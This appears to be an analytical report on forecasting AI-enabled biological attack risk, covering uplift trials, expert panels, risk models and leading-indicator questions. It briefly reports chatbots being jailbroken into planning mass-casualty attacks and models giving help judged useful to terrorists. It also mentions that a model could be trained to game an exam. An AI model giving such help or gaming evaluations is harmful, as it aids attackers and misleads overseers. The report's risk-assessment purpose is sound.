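If AI affects only the laboratory work, the ratio of success rates with and without AI in a trial also applies to the whole attack, but the gain in percentage points is smaller. For example, AI might raise the chance of laboratory success from 5% to 15%, while the chance of managing everything else stays at 1%. The overall chance also triples, from 0.05% to 0.15%, but that is a gain of a tenth of a percentage point instead of ten points. A decision-maker who already has an estimate of the risk without AI can multiply it by the ratio to estimate the risk with AI.

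AI may well affect the other steps, though, for example when a chatbot company reports a plotter to the police. It might also change how many people try. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were more accurate and more confident, and people who feel capable may attempt things they would otherwise have dropped.

The average result among volunteers can also mislead, because a successful attacker is unlikely to be average and may be unusually able, unusually patient, or already trained. In the Active Site trial, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reasoning had nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells. METR says in its post on the trial that trials with experts will be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Such trials could also produce dangerous knowledge.

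Very little of this evidence is about chemical weapons. No participant in the laboratory trials described here was asked to make a chemical, and Active Site mentions chemical synthesis only as a skill that future trials might cover. The materials and skills are different enough that a result about growing cells or assembling DNA can't stand in for one about chemistry. Forecasters therefore have little trial evidence on how AI might change the number of small chemical incidents.

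### How old the results are when they arrive

The Active Site trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and its paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. METR says four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended.

METR argues in its post that skilled staff are scarcer than funding for trials like this one. The trial cost $1.9 million, far less than the $13 billion a year that a good trial was worth in the worked example. The organisers estimate that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million, and another biology exam cost $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, including design, ethics approval and recruitment. METR also argues that later trials should be quicker because the team now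 knows how to run one.

The post proposes a new trial every six months. If each trial started with the newest models and took eight months to publish, the latest published result would always describe models between eight and 14 months old. According to the post, that delay is acceptable for models that a company can still restrict after release, but not for releases that nobody can reverse.

Quick tests could provide evidence between trials if they reproduced the points where people got stuck. The Los Alamos researchers suggest running large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then testing every new model on those points. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar by checking whether 2026 models still made mistakes found in the 2025 transcripts. Such a test can show within days that a particular obstacle is gone, but not how many more novices would finish.

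## Forecasts that connect an early result with the risk of attack

Someone has to convert a trial's success rate or an exam score into an annual probability of attack before a decision-maker can use it in the rule for adopting a safeguard. One way is to use a conditional forecast, which gives a probability assuming that some other event has happened. A forecaster might put next year's risk of attack at 0.3% as things stand, and at 0.9% if a trial finds that AI triples novices' success. If the trial does find a tripling, the decision-maker can use 0.9% in the rule the same day. A forecaster who gives 0.3% in both cases thinks the trial's result has no bearing on the risk of attack, however well the researchers run the trial.

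### A survey that gave an exam score a meaning

The two risk levels in the worked example, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, are a pair of this kind. They come from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that risk would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives 0.3% and 1.5% as the experts' medians and reports that the superforecasters' results were similar.

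| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under these demanding safeguards, companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and not offer the most capable ones for download, and major economies would require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The forecast risk with these safeguards falls to 0.4% from 1.25%, not from the study's other headline figure of 1.5%. The 68% cut is close to the 70% in the worked example. The American screening policy, which binds only people who take federal life-sciences money, is much weaker than what the experts had in mind.

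In the middle rows of the table, the median risk is slightly lower if half of non-experts could make a live virus than if a model got a high exam score. This is odd because the first result would be far more alarming. The difference may be noise in a panel of 46, but it suggests that many of the experts expected a model with that score to be very useful in a laboratory.

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Matching the top team was harder than beating a typical specialist. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, about twice the virologists' average. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, which was to give strong answers to long written questions about biological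 threats.

Anyone who had put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI met the condition, and who then learned only that AI had met it, should have moved to 1.5%. In the worked example, the $100 billion safeguard is worth adopting when the risk is above 0.71%, so the exam result alone would have reversed the decision.

Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% probably reflects the speed of AI progress. The scenario assumed a result in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who had expected it after 2030 would learn that AI can troubleshoot virology experiments, but also that AI is years ahead of their expectations and will be even more capable by 2028. So the rise isn't an estimate of the harm done by skill at virology questions, and the risk wouldn't drop back to 0.3% if a company trained its model to fail the exam.

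### Checking one person's forecasts against each other

Nobody has to wait for an epidemic to find out whether a forecaster's numbers fit together. Her overall risk must be an average of the risk if AI meets the condition and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If c is the chance that AI meets the condition and x is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × x.

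The risk x can't be negative, so c can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. It is 20% only if she thinks there is no risk unless AI meets the condition. If she puts x at 0.2%, c has to be about 8%.

If a person gave an overall risk of 0.3%, a risk of 1.5% if the condition were met, and an even chance of the condition being met, her answers would be inconsistent, because the last two imply an overall risk of at least 0.75%. Organisers can catch this while the survey is still open and ask her which number she wants to change. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, most participants expected the capability after 2030, so a chance well under 20% for early 2026 would have been natural.

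The check works for individuals but not for group medians, because the median for each question can come from a different person. Each of these three invented forecasters is consistent.

| | Chance of the condition | Risk if AI meets it | Risk if AI doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster C | 5% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
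| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

If one person had given the four numbers in the bottom row, she would be badly inconsistent, because her overall estimate of the risk should be 0.85%. The rise in the median from 0.3% to 1.5% also doesn't mean that the typical expert expected a fivefold increase. Forecaster A expects the risk to rise by a third, and Forecaster C expects a tenfold rise.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

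*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later study by the institute. In it, 77 people predicted the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks in the Active Site trial, and then estimated the risk of an outbreak. The first prediction could be scored against the trial's result.

| | Internet only | With AI |
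|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest. Virologists were furthest off, perhaps because it is hard to remember how long a skill took to learn. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although the order held in more than 75% of simulated resamplings of the answers.

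The ranking is also based on success rates, whereas uplift compares success with and without AI. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.33, and the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of about 1.4 when they pooled all the trial's tasks. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but they may have been the most accurate about AI's effect.

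The panel's median estimate for 2028 was a 0.3% risk of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 panel members answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

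Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial, with newer models, came out differently. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% did, compared with 5% of the group with only the internet, it was 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it was 1.3%.

A fivefold rise in novices' success therefore went with only a 2.3-fold rise in risk. This is reasonable, because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, and a trial with novices shows little about either. Suppose a share s of the risk rises in step with novices' success and the rest stays fixed. Then

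1 + 4s = 0.7/0.3, so s = 1/3.

The answer for a tenfold rise implies almost the same share, 37%. The panel answered roughly as if a third of the risk came from people like the volunteers, which is more useful to know than any of the separate percentages. A reader who thinks the share is closer to a tenth or to nine tenths can redo the calculation.

The panel lowered its risk forecast less after the real result than its hypothetical answers had implied. In the hypothetical questions, a success rate of 5% instead of 25% cut the median risk by more than half. When the panel learned that the true rate was 5.2%, after a median prediction of 27%, its median risk forecast fell by a third. Panel members changed their minds much more about whether novices could make a virus than about the risk of an outbreak. This is defensible, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and the risk forecast was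 for 2028.

The answers were also closer together the second time. By then people had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the closer agreement isn't evidence that the answers were more accurate.

After seeing the results, the panel expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the study and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts may well be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held the volunteers back, and the earlier panel's forecast for the virology exam had been off by years. If a repeat did find 25%, the result would shock nearly everyone who took part, and the 0.7% figure would become much more important.

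### Why the estimate was still 0.3%

Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, so the 77 people gave their forecasts at least four months after o3 had matched the top team of virologists. Their median was 0.3%, the same as before, although the earlier survey implied it should have been near 1.5%. About three quarters of the panel gave 1% or less.

One explanation is that these were different people answering a different question. Wording does matter. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page, the forecast for the question about engineered disease was 7% in late 2025, with about four years to run, or roughly 1.8% a year. That is six times the panel's figure for a related danger, though the RAND question also counts diseases of animals and plants. But the known difference between the institute's two questions doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the later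 one also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths, which should have made its probability a little higher.

The mix of people differed too, since the later median included superforecasters, but superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the earlier survey. Luck in who took part can't explain much either. If half of such people would say 1.5% or more, the chance that three quarters of a group of 77 would say 1% or less is below one in 10,000. The later panel could have come from a less worried population, but that would take quite a coincidence, since its members would have had to start out about five times less worried than the earlier experts and then become five times more worried because of the exam, arriving at exactly the same number.

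Safeguards are a better explanation, at least in part. OpenAI had launched its agent with extra protections in July 2025, and forecasters may have expected other companies to do the same. If safeguards cut the risk by 68%, as in the earlier survey, 1.5% becomes 0.48%, which is most of the way back to 0.3%. However, the protections on one company's model were a small part of the package behind the 68% figure, which also included compulsory DNA screening in major economies and no downloadable versions of the most capable models.

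The remaining explanation is that people don't revise their forecasts as they said they would when the condition is met. They can easily tell a survey that a result would alarm them. But when it arrives, daily life hasn't changed and the model has obvious faults, so their old estimate still seems about right. Some of the 77 may not have heard about the exam.

A forecaster can have a good reason to depart from her conditional forecast once the condition is met, because that forecast is an average over the different ways AI might meet it. Suppose she thinks two are equally likely: either the model is as useful in a laboratory as a team of virologists, and the risk is 2.6%, or it is just very good at exams, and the risk is 0.4%. Her conditional forecast is then 1.5%. If o3 passes and turns out to be mostly good at exams, she should say 0.4%, which is consistent with her earlier forecast.

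This seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap, because the two panels nearly agree when the condition is about people making a virus. The earlier experts gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make one, and the later panel gave 1.3% if half of the volunteers completed the core tasks. The exam figure, 1.5%, looks out of place, and the trial has since shown that a model with a very high exam score can be of little help to a novice in the lab. But the later panel gave its 0.3% before it knew the trial's result, and it had expected AI to more than double the success rate, so some forecasters were probably ignoring the exam without a good reason. Asking the original 46 experts again would help settle the question.

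### Building the link from parts

Those panels gave only a number for each condition. Righetti, who was also one of the researchers behind the earlier survey, built the link from separate estimates that other people can replace. The model covers individuals or groups of up to five people who act alone and deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six numbers:

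- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also manage everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts that probability into expected deaths. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. An arrow in this table marks a number that changes once AI passes Righetti's two thresholds.

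| | Biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Product: chance of a release in a year | 0.60% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

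Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the model uses it as a success rate. The bottom row adds up to a 0.8% annual chance of a release without the AI help and 5.7% with it. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at one in five, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's own simulations, which use ranges instead of single numbers, give 0.15% and just over 1.0%.

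The two thresholds are well specified. The first is met if, in a trial, AI enables ten percentage points more graduates to make a live virus within three months. The second is met if graduates in a trial use AI to write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory on average. Help with planning doesn't raise the figure in the third row, because Righetti assumes that the lower ability of the extra people who would get that far roughly cancels it out.

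Of the changes in the table, only the rise from 1% to 11% for graduates comes directly from a trial. That change alone would raise the annual risk from 0.16% to about 0.47%. Righetti assumes the other changes. AI that helps graduates this much would presumably help the other two groups too, and twice as many people without biology PhDs might try if they thought they could succeed. No trial with willing volunteers will measure that doubling, and without it the final risk would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

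Changing these assumptions together also has a larger effect than the separate changes combined. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Multiplying the estimates also makes the final ranges very wide. If five independent estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 12. Some of Righetti's estimates are much less certain than that. For example, the 90% range for the share of biology PhDs who would try is 0.03 to 3 per million. The range for the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it.

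The two estimates share many of the same errors, so their ranges can overlap even if AI raises the risk. If Righetti's figures for how many people would try are ten times too high, both risk estimates are ten times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. This makes the ratio more reliable than either percentage, though it still depends on the guess that more people would try with AI.

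The model can also use real results. The Active Site trial, which tested novices, produced a pooled estimate that AI multiplies laboratory success by about 1.4. If the same multiplier applies to all three groups and nobody becomes more willing to try, the annual risk rises from 0.16% to 0.23%. This calculation doesn't need a panel to interpret the trial result, and someone who thinks the novices' figure is wrong for PhDs can change it for that group alone.

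The reviewers' overall medians were a little lower than Righetti's, but the six subject-matter experts among them expected AI to have a noticeably smaller effect. They thought the number of people able to make a virus would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with Righetti's estimate of a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. They also thought the annual risk would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%, rather than increase sevenfold.

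Still, the reviewers' similar figures only weakly support the model, because the reviewers were not independent of it. They had read a draft with Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The five superforecasters among them had also taken part in the earlier survey, and Righetti used answers from that survey for several of the model's inputs.

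### Nobody has tested the links

These forecasts lead to different decisions about the $100 billion safeguard, which is worth adopting if the risk of attack is above 0.71%. The earlier panel's forecast of 1.5%, tied to the virology exam, would justify adopting it. If a trial passed Righetti's thresholds, Righetti's forecast of 1.0% would also justify it, but the reviewers' 0.6% would not. If a repeat of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift, the risk would be 0.7%, almost exactly the break-even level.

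She can't use scores to decide which of these forecasts to believe. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. Even if it is met, it would take about 285 years without an attack to get ten-to-one evidence for an annual risk of 0.7% over one of 1.5%, and the two panels' forecasts cover only 2028.

The 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% at first and 0.10% after the results, somewhat below the whole panel. Their scores give little reason to trust these estimates more, because the questions tested whether they could predict how novices perform in a laboratory. The risk of an outbreak also depends on how often someone with the necessary laboratory skill will want to kill people and will get away with it for long enough. The 15 also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their initial answers running from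 0.01% to 0.725%.

AI forecasters could greatly reduce the work needed for some of the checking. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already collects weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks, including biological ones, from several leading models. It also covers how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

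An organiser could ask an AI model every week for the overall risk of an attack, the conditional risk and the chance of the condition, and discard any set of answers that was inconsistent. When a condition came true, she could see within days whether the model's estimate moved as far as it had forecast. Few panels of busy virologists would agree to such frequent questioning. But a model could pass both checks every time and still be wrong about the risk of attack by a factor of ten, and it was probably trained on the same surveys that other forecasters have read.

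## Choosing leading-indicator questions

The American military asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON concluded in *Rare Events* (2009) that they could not, because nobody can check such models against events that have never happened. But a catastrophic attack follows a chain of more likely developments that give someone the intent, capability and opportunity to carry it out. People may be able to interrupt this chain at many points, with measures ranging from social policies that reduce the number of people who want to attack to last-minute arrests of plotters.

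Organisers can write leading-indicator questions about those earlier developments. These developments happen more often than attacks, so organisers can score forecasters on them, and some happen early enough for a safeguard to help.

### Small attacks as a guide to large ones

Forecasters can estimate the risk of an event nobody has seen by counting smaller events of the same kind. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale, so records of many small ones help officials judge the risk of a huge one and set building codes. JASON thought a similar model of terrorism might work if it correctly predicted frequent, small attacks and specified how their number relates to the number of large ones. The same process would also have to produce both small and large attacks, and nobody can test whether it does until large ones happen.

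In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used records of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate the probability of large attacks. They left out the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 and fitted three curves to the remaining attacks that killed at least ten people. On one of the curves, a power law, each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes attacks about 25 times as rare. All three curves fitted about equally well, so the records couldn't show which was right.

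| Curve | Chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York, 1968–2007 | Same, 2012–2021, with 400 deadly attacks a year | With 2,000 a year | With 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The historical estimates support the paper's main claim, that an attack of that size wasn't an outlier. The forecasts are much less useful because they range from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and the number of attacks. The method also assumes that the causes of terrorism stay the same. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the paper and several replies to it, critics questioned how to model such extreme events and whether attacks are independent of each other.

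Those forecasts are for about 2,700 deaths, a number that terrorists had already reached once. Extending the power law to 100,000 deaths would make an attack about 150 times rarer, with a roughly 0.04% chance per year if there were 2,000 deadly attacks annually. The other two curves fall faster and would give lower figures. But the data behind all these figures come overwhelmingly from attacks with bombs, guns and fire. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size.

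AI makes this kind of extrapolation even less reliable, because it could change the number of small attacks without changing the number of large ones. If chatbots led to five times as many crude poisonings, the model's estimate of the rate of catastrophic attacks would rise about fivefold, even though starting an epidemic would be as hard as before. AI could also make an epidemic much easier to start while the number of poisonings stayed the same. So for a question about uplift, an earlier step towards a large attack is usually a better indicator than a smaller attack.

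For bioterrorism, JASON suggested collecting data on a "middle ground" of hoaxes, statements of intent and purchases of restricted materials, and checking whether they correlate with failed and small attacks. That is sensible, but some of these signs are easy to misread because a group may hide its work, or exaggerate it to frighten enemies and impress supporters.

### False alarms

JASON found almost no discussion of how many false alarms a warning system for terrorism could tolerate. It cited Chinese earthquake forecasting as a cautionary example. The government correctly predicted a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at Haicheng, but missed one in 1976 that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, more than thirty publicised warnings all proved wrong. The evacuations and lost business cost so much that the government introduced penalties for inaccurate predictions.

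Even a good indicator of a rare event will give mostly false alarms. Suppose an indicator gives a warning in 80% of two-year periods with an attack and in 10% of those without one. In the worked example, the annual risk of attack is 0.54%, or about 1.1% over two years, so 92% of warnings would be false alarms. But a warning would still raise the estimated two-year risk from 1.1% to 8%, far above the level at which the $100 billion safeguard is worth its cost, so the decision-maker should act on it.

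JASON pointed out that the tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. One false alarm a month might be fine if it only leads somebody to look more closely.

Unlike earthquakes, attackers also react to warning systems. They can avoid the signs that police watch for, or produce false ones so that officials raise their threshold for responding.

Hindsight makes choosing indicators look easier than it is. An airport camera filmed Mohammed Atta, one of the hijackers, on the morning of 11 September, but it had also filmed a great many other passengers. People who search the records after an attack will always find clues, and they rarely count the identical clues that no attack followed. Forecasting questions have an advantage because somebody has to write down what will count as a warning before knowing what happens.

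### Five tests for an indicator

A good leading-indicator question about AI and attackers should pass these tests:

- The answer would change the estimated risk of attack.
- The worrying answer has a fair chance of happening. A question that is almost certain to resolve "no" will seldom teach anyone anything.
- The answer comes early enough for someone to deploy a safeguard.
- Outsiders can settle the question from public evidence. A classified finding may be very useful to a government, but forecasters can't be scored on it.
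- Nobody can easily arrange the answer. A company can train its model for a known exam, for instance, and an official can pick a convenient phrase.

Few questions do well on all five. In particular, a forecaster can't think an answer likely if it would raise her estimate fivefold.

A post on eliciting such forecasts, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, adds that an indicator must not share its criterion with the outcome it predicts. Without this rule, the best indicator of an attack before 2030 would be an attack in 2029, which already meets the criterion for the outcome.

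### Measuring how informative a question is

*Conditional Trees*, a study of AI risk by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most serious attempt so far to find indicator questions systematically. The outcome being forecast was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. In 24 interviews of about an hour each, experts and superforecasters described events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of that risk. The researchers turned these events into the study's 75 questions.

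Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The team chose 13 questions, mostly because those had done well in early ratings, and asked the superforecasters to spend around 20 minutes on each. It compared the results with the same forecasters' answers to popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

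McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", which invites confusion with decision value. It actually measures informativeness, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move her probability on another. Let u be her current probability of the outcome, c the chance that the indicator question resolves "yes", and a and b her probabilities for the outcome after a "yes" and a "no". A move from u to a new probability x counts as

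D(x) = x ln(x/u) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − u)).

This is zero if x equals u and grows as they move apart. Informativeness is the average move as a share of the largest possible one:

[c D(a) + (1 − c) D(b)] / [−u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)].

The denominator is how much she would gain from learning for certain whether the outcome will happen. A question whose answer settled this would score 100%, and an irrelevant question would score zero.

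Suppose a forecaster puts next year's risk of attack at 0.3%. She gives a trial an 8% chance of an alarming result, which would raise her estimate to 1.5%. Any other result would lower it to just under 0.2%. Then D(a) is 0.0122 and D(b) is 0.0002, so the average move is 0.08 × 0.0122 + 0.92 × 0.0002, or about 0.0012. The largest possible average move is 0.0204, so the question scores 5.7%.

That would be a high score in the study. The best 2030 question had an average score of only 3.6%. It asked whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things like voting, moving freely or using their money. That average depended largely on one person's answer. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which produced a score of 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the interview questions' ninefold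 advantage would shrink to about sixfold.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the forecasting platforms. The eight superforecasters had helped choose the interview questions they later rated, whereas the platform questions were popular ones that nobody had written to help forecast extinction. It is unsurprising, then, that the interview questions scored higher, but the size of the gap suggests that popular questions are a poor source of indicators.

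A more basic limitation is that the measure records what forecasters expect to learn, and they may be wrong. Nobody has checked whether they change their minds as predicted. The eight superforecasters often gave inconsistent probabilities at first, and they disagreed with the experts about which questions mattered. One question was whether a panel of specialists would conclude that pathogens that could cause extinction were possible and would soon be practical at fairly low cost. On average, the superforecasters expected a "yes" to almost double their estimate of the risk from AI. The few experts who rated the question expected a "yes" to lower their estimate slightly, and found the question much less informative.

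McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters valued the question because it covers only whether harm is feasible, not whether anyone wants to cause it. This is useful for writing questions about attackers, because forecasters can often agree on what would show that something had become feasible, even if they disagree about how many people would try it.

The method took a lot of work, but AI can probably do much of it now. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a small public event in 2023 where judges compared indicator questions written by people with questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5. The judges didn't know which were which, and on average they found the model's questions more informative. The test was very small, but current models are much more capable than GPT-3.5.

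### An informative question can be useless

A question's decision value depends on whether its answer would change a choice, which the informativeness formula does not account for. This table compares the alarming trial result with an invented indicator that is much more likely to resolve "yes". In both cases, the starting risk is 0.3%, and the safeguard again removes 70% of an expected loss of $20 trillion.

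| | Alarming trial result | Milder indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 8% | 50% |
| Annual risk after "yes" | 1.5% | 0.59% |
| Annual risk after "no" | Just under 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Informativeness | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Decision value if the safeguard costs $100 billion a year | $8.8 billion a year | 0 |
| Decision value if it costs $50 billion a year | $12.8 billion a year | $16.3 billion a year |

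The milder indicator is more informative, but if the safeguard costs $100 billion, it has no value for the decision, because even a "yes" leaves the risk below the 0.71% needed for the safeguard to break even. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, the break-even risk is 0.36%, and the milder indicator becomes the better one.

Ranking questions by informativeness is a good way to cut a list of 75 to ten, especially if many people with different decisions to make will use the answers. A company considering one safeguard should then ask which of the ten answers could move its risk estimate across its threshold for that safeguard.

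### Comparing the kinds of indicator

The entries in this table are rough judgements about the next two years or so.

| Kind of indicator | How much a worrying answer would raise the risk estimate | Chance of a worrying answer | Time left to act | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated laboratory trial | A lot, for attackers like the volunteers | Modest | Probably a year or more | Organisers test old models or teach the volunteers badly |
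| Official assessment | Moderately | Fair | Probably months or more | Officials are overcautious, or keep a finding secret |
| Foiled plot or prosecution | A lot, if AI got the plotter past a real obstacle | Low | Unknown, perhaps none | Plotters hide their use of AI, or blame it |
| Company's misuse report | Usually a little | High | Unknown | The company decides what to look for and publish |
| State of safeguards | Moderately | Fair | Often a year or more | Companies fix only the prompts that testers used |

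Laboratory trials make the best indicators overall, because only they compare people who have AI with people who don't. But a forecasting question about a trial's result depends on somebody running the trial. "Will a trial show a large effect by 2028?" can resolve "no" because AI doesn't help or because nobody found the staff to run a trial, and these mean very different things for safety. The question writer should annul the question if no suitable trial is run, and ask separately whether one will be.

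An official assessment can draw on secret intelligence and tests of unreleased models. But the criterion needs to exclude precautionary labels like the one OpenAI gave its agent in 2025, since these show that a company couldn't rule out a danger, which is weaker evidence of danger than a positive finding.

Plots that merely involve AI have become too common to be a useful signal. ICCT, the counter-terrorism institute, counted eleven in about 22 months. At that rate, the chance of another within a year is over 99%, so forecasters would learn almost nothing from asking whether one will occur. The criterion has to require a biological or chemical agent and a specific role for AI.

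Criminal charges suit leading-indicator questions fairly well because they are public and dated and come long before a verdict, though a charge is only an allegation. In October 2026, for example, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reported a federal indictment. The report didn't mention AI, so the case shouldn't count towards an AI indicator.

A foiled plot can be evidence against uplift. If a plotter had a chatbot's help for six months and still produced nothing dangerous, forecasters should probably lower their estimates of uplift a little. A question that counts every plot as a "yes" would lead them to raise their estimates instead.

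Misuse reports from AI companies are the weakest of the five indicators to base forecasting questions on. A company that doubles its monitoring staff may well report twice as many cases even if the danger hasn't changed, and one that doesn't look for misuse will report none. The details of a single case can still be very revealing, so these reports are better for suggesting questions than for settling them.

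Outsiders can test safeguards without the company's cooperation. In November 2026, federal investigators posing as ordinary users were reported to have got harmful help from four leading chatbots (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 AI models gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists. Neither test measured uplift, but if trials had already shown that a model helps novices, a test like these could show whether its safeguards were keeping that help from attackers.

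### When the indicator is itself an attack

A small biological or chemical attack would change many forecasters' estimates, but it may come too late. By then, the attacker has already completed most of the necessary steps, and someone else may be close to doing the same.

A failed attack sometimes leaves time to prevent a later one, if anyone notices it. In June 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax near Tokyo. According to JASON, the attack failed only because the group had mistakenly used a harmless vaccine strain. About two years later the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands. That would have been plenty of time to investigate the group, but the research JASON cites on the strain dates from 2001.

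People's response to an attack could also make later attacks less likely. In the worked example, a small attack that is five times as likely in the high-risk world would raise the estimated annual risk of a catastrophe from 0.54% to 0.97%. If the government responded with a safeguard that removed 70% of the risk, the estimate would fall to 0.29%, lower than before the attack.

A small attack can look irrelevant to later risk if it would also prompt stronger safeguards. For example, a forecaster who gives that response a 63% probability could put the later risk at 0.54% whether or not the small attack happens. The question's informativeness would then be zero, even though she would learn a great deal from the attack about how dangerous the world is. Organisers can separate what the attack reveals from the effect of new safeguards by also asking for the risk if safeguards stay as they are.

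In *Conditional Trees*, one of the eight superforecasters thought extinction would become less likely if AI systems shut many people out of voting or their bank accounts, and three thought it would make no difference. They may have had this kind of response in mind.

### A worked set of questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock for clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is emerging. The draft cluster below applies that idea to AI help for attackers. The lead times are guesses at how long before a major attack, if one happens, each answer might come. JASON's rough timeline for a biological attack includes months or years of preparation, so answers about what AI can do should come earlier than answers about plots.

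| Question | Draft criterion for "yes" | Date | Expected lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help novices in the laboratory? | A randomised trial with at least 75 novices per group, using models released in 2026 or later, reports that at least 25% of the AI group completed a full set of harmless tasks. That share must be at least three times the internet-only group's. Annulled if nobody publishes such a trial. | 30 June 2028 | One to three years | Covers only the technical work, and nobody may run the trial |
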